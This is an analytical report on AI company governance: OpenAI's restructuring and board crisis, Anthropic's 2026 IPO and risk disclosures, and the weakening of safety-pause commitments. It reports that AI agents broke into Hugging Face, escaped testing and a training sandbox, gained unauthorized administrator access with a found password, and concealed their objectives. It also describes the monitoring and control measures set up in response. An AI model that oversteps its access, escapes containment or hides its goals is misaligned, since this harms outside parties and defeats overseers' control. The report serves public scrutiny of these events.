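OpenAI did not disclose the details of its profit caps before abolishing them, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much the company would have had to earn before the nonprofit began to receive profits.

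### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

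The nonprofit controlled a company whose value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave, and in Microsoft's computers, which Microsoft could use for other work. Many employees also owned a share of future profits and hoped to sell some of it soon, so they had an incentive to favor growth, as outside investors did.

Altman's firing was a poor test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous product. The directors said he had not been candid with them but explained little else, and they never cited a specific danger that might have led some employees to accept a delay. The episode shows that legal control was not enough against united opposition from staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier, at least when the board made a weak case for its decision.

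Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that the episode also set off the effort to restructure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit would lose all control and do charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

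### Who owns OpenAI now

The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. The Foundation's $130 billion stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

| Owner | Share at closing | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

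All of these owners now hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns. In the old company, the nonprofit reportedly had only about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps. Whether the public gained or lost from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. For example, if the caps had totaled $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received 2% of profits until everyone else had collected that amount, and all profits after that. The $1 trillion is hypothetical because the real caps are secret.

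| Total profits | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the change leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI earns less than about $1.35 trillion, and far worse off if it earns several times that. The subsidiary's founders wrote the cap for the second case, in which one company captures much of the wealth that AGI creates.

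The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favoring speed when caution would serve the public better. The nonprofit's old right to above-cap profits also rewarded enormous growth, but the warrant adds a deadline, which gives the Foundation a reason to hurry.

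The nonprofit also gave up its freedom to decide that nobody should sell AGI, a loss that is harder to price. It had that freedom because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new terms Microsoft has access through 2032, including to AGI models.

### What the attorneys general required

The Foundation's power over the business comes from a special class of stock called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and the Group needs its written approval to change the mission or sell major assets. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose the board, because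 that power is separate from its 26% stake.

Other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. That protection is weaker if new share sales dilute the Foundation's stake.

On safety, the two states obtained nearly the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

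- On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the Group's board but not sit on it.
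- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must have no seat on the Group's board.

Not For Private Gain notes that both attorneys general also required 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission, an annual public progress report, and regular meetings with their offices.

On paper, this rule goes further than the requirements for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh profit against safety. Its effect depends largely on what counts as a safety issue. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering decisions such as lobbying, and the committee's detailed powers are in an unpublished document from September 2024. The published terms do not specify whether the pace of development is a safety issue or a business decision. If it is a business decision, the directors can consider shareholders' returns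 when setting the pace.

### Whether OpenAI needed to drop the cap

OpenAI argues that it could not raise enough money without the change. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), added that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. A charity would have little influence over how AGI turns out if the company it controls lacked the money to compete.

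SoftBank's condition is strong evidence that keeping the old structure would have cost OpenAI investment, but not that OpenAI couldn't raise money under a cap. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024, when the cap still applied, although they may already have expected its removal. Their dislike of the cap also suggests that some thought their returns could exceed it, since otherwise it would have cost them nothing. Some may have objected less to the limit than to the unusual stock, which would have been hard to sell to the public. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share sale in 2026.

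Some safety advocates conclude more generally that only profit-maximizing companies can stay at the frontier. They argue that the investors and cloud companies that pay for frontier models can choose between developers, and will prefer one that is unlikely to leave an expensive model unreleased. A developer that keeps its restrictions once they start costing its funders a lot of money will lose funding and fall behind, and a less restricted one will take its place.

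The end of the profit cap fits this argument well. So does *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), which finds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest, despite their different legal structures. However, three companies are too few to isolate the effect of structure, and a company may choose growth because its leaders sincerely think the mission requires it.

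The safety conditions fit less well with the description of OpenAI as "profit-maximizing". Investors put billions into the company even though its directors must ignore investors' interests on safety questions. Perhaps they found that condition tolerable or doubted that anyone would enforce it. If the Foundation blocked a lucrative release and OpenAI then tried to raise money, investors' response would be better evidence. The description is also odd because OpenAI loses money and its backers have so far paid for growth.

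The restructuring is therefore good evidence that OpenAI changed its rules because it needed capital. It is weaker evidence that the change sped up AI development, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved if it had kept the cap and raised less. The extra money paid for computing power, so a capped OpenAI would probably have been slower. Whether the whole industry would have been slower depends on how much of that money would have gone to rivals instead.

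### The objection that OpenAI gave away a public asset

Critics say that OpenAI held its future profits in trust for the public and gave much of them to investors. Not For Private Gain calls the result a loss for the public unless the nonprofit's 26% stake and warrant together match the expected value of what it gave up, which the group describes as unlikely. But the group also calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion.

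A second complaint is that the Foundation controls the company in name only. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert itself in 2023, but its failure supports Weissman's point.

The Foundation has been slow to become the giant charity that OpenAI promised. It held $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.02% of its assets. This comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation received its new stake only in late October and cannot spend shares until it sells them. It has pledged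 $25 billion for health research and for protection against AI's dangers.

Musk took the objection to court in 2024, accusing OpenAI of breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure under his control, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so he stood to gain if OpenAI lost.

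In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the lateness of the suit was a question of fact. The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's share sale, but the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged the charity or whether the restructuring was fair.

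### The first year under the agreement

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but did not fulfill their intent. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the Group's board. The Foundation appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine directors must switch between a duty to the mission and a duty to a company with shareholders, sometimes over the same decision.

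The *Report Card* also faults OpenAI for dissolving its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It says that the Foundation must properly staff the safety committee, which overstates the agreement. California's text contains no such duty. It entitles the Foundation to whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs from the business, but a committee of part-time directors might never ask for them.

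The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the agents behind the break-in escaped during internal testing, before any release. The committee also has broader authority to review how OpenAI develops models, which covered such tests but did not prevent the escape.

California sued both the Foundation and the Group on November 16, 2026, a year after accepting OpenAI's safety commitments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply to any business, and is not asking the court to undo the restructuring.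 In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

### Who spoke for the public

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice considers OpenAI's to be "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent a year reviewing the restructuring, hired a financial adviser and won concessions that OpenAI had not offered. Critics sent open letters to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but neither put the restructuring to a public vote.

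Charity law normally has an official defend the interests of a large charity's beneficiaries, because they are too numerous to consult. That gives the public a representative who can go to court, which people outside OpenAI otherwise lacked. It does not amount to permission for the risk, because the attorneys general asked whether the restructuring protected the charity's mission and assets, and nobody had asked them to decide whether OpenAI should build AGI at all.

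The attorneys general of California and Delaware also answer to voters in their own states. California's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state and mentions the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. Those are legitimate concerns for an elected California official, but most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe live outside both states and cannot vote in either.

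## Anthropic's 2026 share sale and what it told investors

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, is also a public benefit corporation. In November 2026 it raised money from the general public through an initial public offering (IPO). American law requires a company selling shares to the public to publish a prospectus, a document describing its business and its risks. Anthropic therefore had to describe the dangers of its own products, and buyers could sue if it misled them or left out anything important.

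### The largest share sale on record

On November 17 Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and 980 million shares. That raised $81.3 billion, more than the record $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The banks running the sale then took up an option on 147 million more shares, and seven suppliers and partners bought stock privately at the same price. Anthropic (2026) published the final figures:

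| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 1,103.4 million | $91.58 billion |
| Existing holders' shares sold to the public | 23.6 million | $1.96 billion |
| Private sale to suppliers and partners | 313.3 million | $26.00 billion |
| Total | 1,440.3 million | $119.54 billion |

Anthropic kept about $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day just above $97, 17% over the offer price, Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day and fell below $83 within a week, Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026).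 But by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini.

### What the money is for

Anthropic did not need the money to cover losses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the sale. He adds that it will need more computing power than it has ordered.

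Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annual sales at the third quarter's rate. The actual payments will vary from year to year, but the company has to keep its sales high for a long time.

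*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage quickly. Missing one payment could trigger defaults elsewhere and cause Anthropic to lose access to computing power. A long pause would therefore be expensive. Ordering too little computing power is also expensive, because Anthropic then has to rent more at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on such rentals in the third quarter, at far higher prices than under its long contracts, which gives it a reason to sign more long leases.

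Growth can also make it easier for a company to afford a delay. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, so the company could probably survive a pause of a few months if most customers stayed.

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Several supply Anthropic, so they gain from its growth as both sellers and shareholders. They have no votes, but suppliers can exert influence without voting, as Microsoft did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

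### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic published the first version of its prospectus on October 26. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mills puts that section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length alone proves little, since a company is more likely to be sued for omitting a risk than for listing too many. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common.

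The content is more unusual. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company worry that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The passage reports this worry without endorsing it, and it gives no probability. Amodei has personally put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger in order to sound like a normal company. That is a fair criticism of this passage, but other warnings are much more concrete:

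- Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are "incomplete", and people have already got around them.
- Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.
- Models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure whether they behave as intended.
- Four models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator and reach someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the tests.

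Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models. It adds that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, Mills reports. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this gap between capability and safety produces the danger. In a November 2 update, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach its own safety framework's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress.

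Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. He concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will accept the other parts of pacing only if they bind the whole industry.

This is better evidence for the first charge than Russell's private conversations with executives, because Anthropic made these statements publicly and can be sued over them. Still, a risk factor describes what could happen, and Anthropic did not admit that competition had already made it cut back on safety.

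### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to make decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets them out:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Suppliers and partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
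| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, four of them filled, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support that view.

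The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop the release of a model they thought too dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the directors. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

The trust can also lose its majority when its seats are empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), on October 7 the trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie.

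Public benefit status, unlike the trust, changes what directors may consider. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, and its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors had a duty to sell to Musk because he offered so much, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

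The duty leaves directors broad discretion. Under Delaware's corporation law, they meet it by making any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a company of Anthropic's size they must together hold at least $2 million of stock. The directors must consider the people a catastrophe would harm, but those people cannot sue them for failing to do so.

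### Whether public shareholders could undo these protections

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic tells buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, Lichtenberg reports. If the founders cannot agree among themselves, their special share follows the split in the Class A vote, which gives the public some influence. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, only about a third of the directors will come up for election each year, so outsiders could take over the board only slowly.

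Investors could originally remove the trust more easily. Its designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. The required majority would rise as the technology grew more powerful. Fortune (2026) called this provision a "kill switch" in June. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

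On paper, Anthropic is well protected from its new shareholders, but its founders and employees have financial interests of their own. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Many employees own stock too. The people who can overrule the trust would therefore lose money if caution lowered the share price, much like the OpenAI employees who opposed their board in 2023.

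Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has already faced one version of that test. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for a principle. But the dispute was about what customers may do with its models, so it gives little evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a better model.

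### What buyers receive and other people do not

The prospectus cover states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. The law requires Anthropic to describe the risk and lets each investor decide whether to accept it. Those who buy can sue if the warnings were false. Their financial loss cannot exceed the purchase price, and they may profit.

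The prospectus is public, so people who own no shares can read it, but they have no way to refuse the physical risk it describes. Anthropic wrote it for investors, so it presents the dangers in terms of what they have at stake, as events that "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition". Declining to buy shares protects a person's savings but does not reduce their exposure to a catastrophe.

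Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and considers a project that would earn its shareholders $20 billion but add a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, which is less than the project would earn them. Everyone else's expected loss is $1 trillion. These numbers are invented, but Nolan reports that Anthropic itself warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear the uncovered damage, the hazard externality that Gan's model leaves out.

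Disclosing the risk of human extinction also does little to make investors demand protection against it. Someone choosing between Anthropic shares and a government bond can ignore that risk, because extinction would make both worthless. A high share price therefore doesn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely. Smaller disasters do affect the choice, because a scandal or a ban could ruin Anthropic while the bond still paid.

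Airlines and chemical companies also sell shares without asking the people who live near their airports and factories, and nobody expects securities law to make them ask. Permission can be required separately, as when a nuclear power company needs a license from a public authority, which can refuse. The prospectus was never meant to obtain public consent, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for not obtaining it there, though the company can no longer claim that it did not know about the risk.

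### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic defends its part in the race by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study those dangers. A leading company may also influence its rivals' standards and get more attention from governments. Staying at the frontier is expensive, so on this view the share sale serves Anthropic's mission.

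The argument is weaker if every developer uses it. OpenAI also says it needs vast resources to fulfill its mission, and AI is coming "anyway" partly because such companies keep building it. Anthropic might even add to the danger, although the economic models give different answers on whether another competitor makes a race riskier. Much also depends on whether Anthropic's investors would otherwise have funded a less careful company.

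Being at the frontier helps only if the company uses that position. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic will not slow down alone, the company is giving up the limited benefit that Gan finds in one firm's restraint. Amodei has instead called for rules that bind every developer, and governments may take that call more seriously because he runs a leading company. Other developers can also influence the leading companies, and Kreps wonders whether competition from permissive Chinese models will lead American companies to rethink their safeguards.

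The larger problem is that the argument justifies raising more money and releasing models faster whenever staying at the frontier requires it. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic specified what evidence would persuade it that taking part was doing more harm than good.

### Whether danger is a selling point

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom as another form of hype, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Anthropic does pair warnings with claims about AI's power in its prospectus. It ranks AI among "the most consequential technologies in human history" and says that it could bring cures for major diseases within reach, ABC News reports.

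Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, and at a higher price, so the warnings did not scare buyers away. But a company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year would have attracted investors anyway. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic played the danger down also counts against the theory that it used fear to sell shares, since a company doing that would have played the danger up. Some disclosures, such as the break-ins during testing and the limits of insurance, seem more likely to worry buyers than to attract them.

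## Safety promises and pauses under competition

In 2026 Anthropic warned investors that its models' abilities might grow faster than its safety measures. It had promised in 2023 to stop training if that happened, but it withdrew most of the promise in February 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training twice later that year. These decisions are better evidence about the first charge than executives' statements about what investors would allow, because both companies had to choose between speed and safety.

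### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for what it will test and what safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic (2023) modeled its original policy loosely on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

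Anthropic planned to test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold. It set the tests to give a warning while a further sixfold increase still separated the model from real danger, so a model that crossed the warning line just after one test would be tested again before it became dangerous. If a model failed and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

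These promises are voluntary, although some governments now require developers to publish a framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of its safety policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto under the policy. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but does not need permission from anyone outside the company.

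### Exceptions for careless rivals

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

OpenAI made a broader exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* cites the need to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI set four conditions: it would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep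 its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

By May 2025, Anthropic had a similar exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them, because it would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

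The argument that a second careless company adds only a little risk is fairly good for misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from another. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each company's model is a separate chance for something to go wrong. If every careless developer has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does so is about 19% with four developers and about 23% with five. The fifth adds about four percentage points, almost as much as the first. Neither company limited its exception to misuse.

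### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, divides the old commitments into two parts. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

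| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent stopgaps, and pause training of stronger models until security is ready | Assess and publish the risk; delay only in two situations |
| A rival is less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Who approves changes | Board, after consulting the trust | Board, after consulting the trust | Board, after consulting the trust |

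The two situations concern "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

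Anthropic still promises to wait if it is well ahead or if all its competitors are careful. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Russell describes, where a promise to pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't replace the promise.

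The new policy adds some checks. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and explain why the benefits justify them. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trust therefore has more power over an individual decision than over the policy as a whole. But the 2026 list of governance commitments omits the promise to keep enough money for a pause, and Anthropic has since taken on computing contracts that would make a long pause very expensive.

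### The reasons Anthropic gave

In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed its promise because it expected this situation, which it says had not yet happened.

In the announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, its models passed the quick tests, but slower laboratory trials gave unclear results and finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that nobody can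 currently protect a model against the most capable government hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

In other statements, Anthropic put more weight on competitors. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

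Even people close to the company disagree about how firm the old promise was. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others made none. The insider concedes that Anthropic gave many people the impression that it had bound itself. A reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the company was bound.

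The texts only partly support the insider. The 2025 footnote states the warning plainly, but the 2023 policy allows for such a case only in an extreme emergency and otherwise rejects comparison with competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the commitment broken. He thinks blaming competitive pressure leaves a lot out but is not wrong.

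The old promise did have an effect while it was practical to keep. Anthropic says it built better filters against weapons-related requests to meet its Level 3 standard, which it put into force in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the harder levels.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the top danger level in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, sets out what stopped:

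- OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case.
- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no date for starting it.

Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the newly secured systems first. It wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

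The second pause began after an AI agent got around the limits of a closed training environment on September 20 and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its latest models, and stopped any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for businesses kept running as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more safety measures. It announced the pause on September 25 and, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, ended it on October 1. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

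These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the first charge, that competition forces a company to keep going whatever happens. OpenAI accepted real setbacks even though no law required it to stop. The large training run is better evidence than either short pause, because OpenAI held it back without knowing how long the delay would last.

But the August pause did little to slow OpenAI's product releases. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, yet it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Within another week it revealed that it had an even stronger model, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August. The count includes experiments of every size, so it could rise while the largest runs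 were on hold, but it shows that research as a whole had not stopped.

### Whether rivals gained

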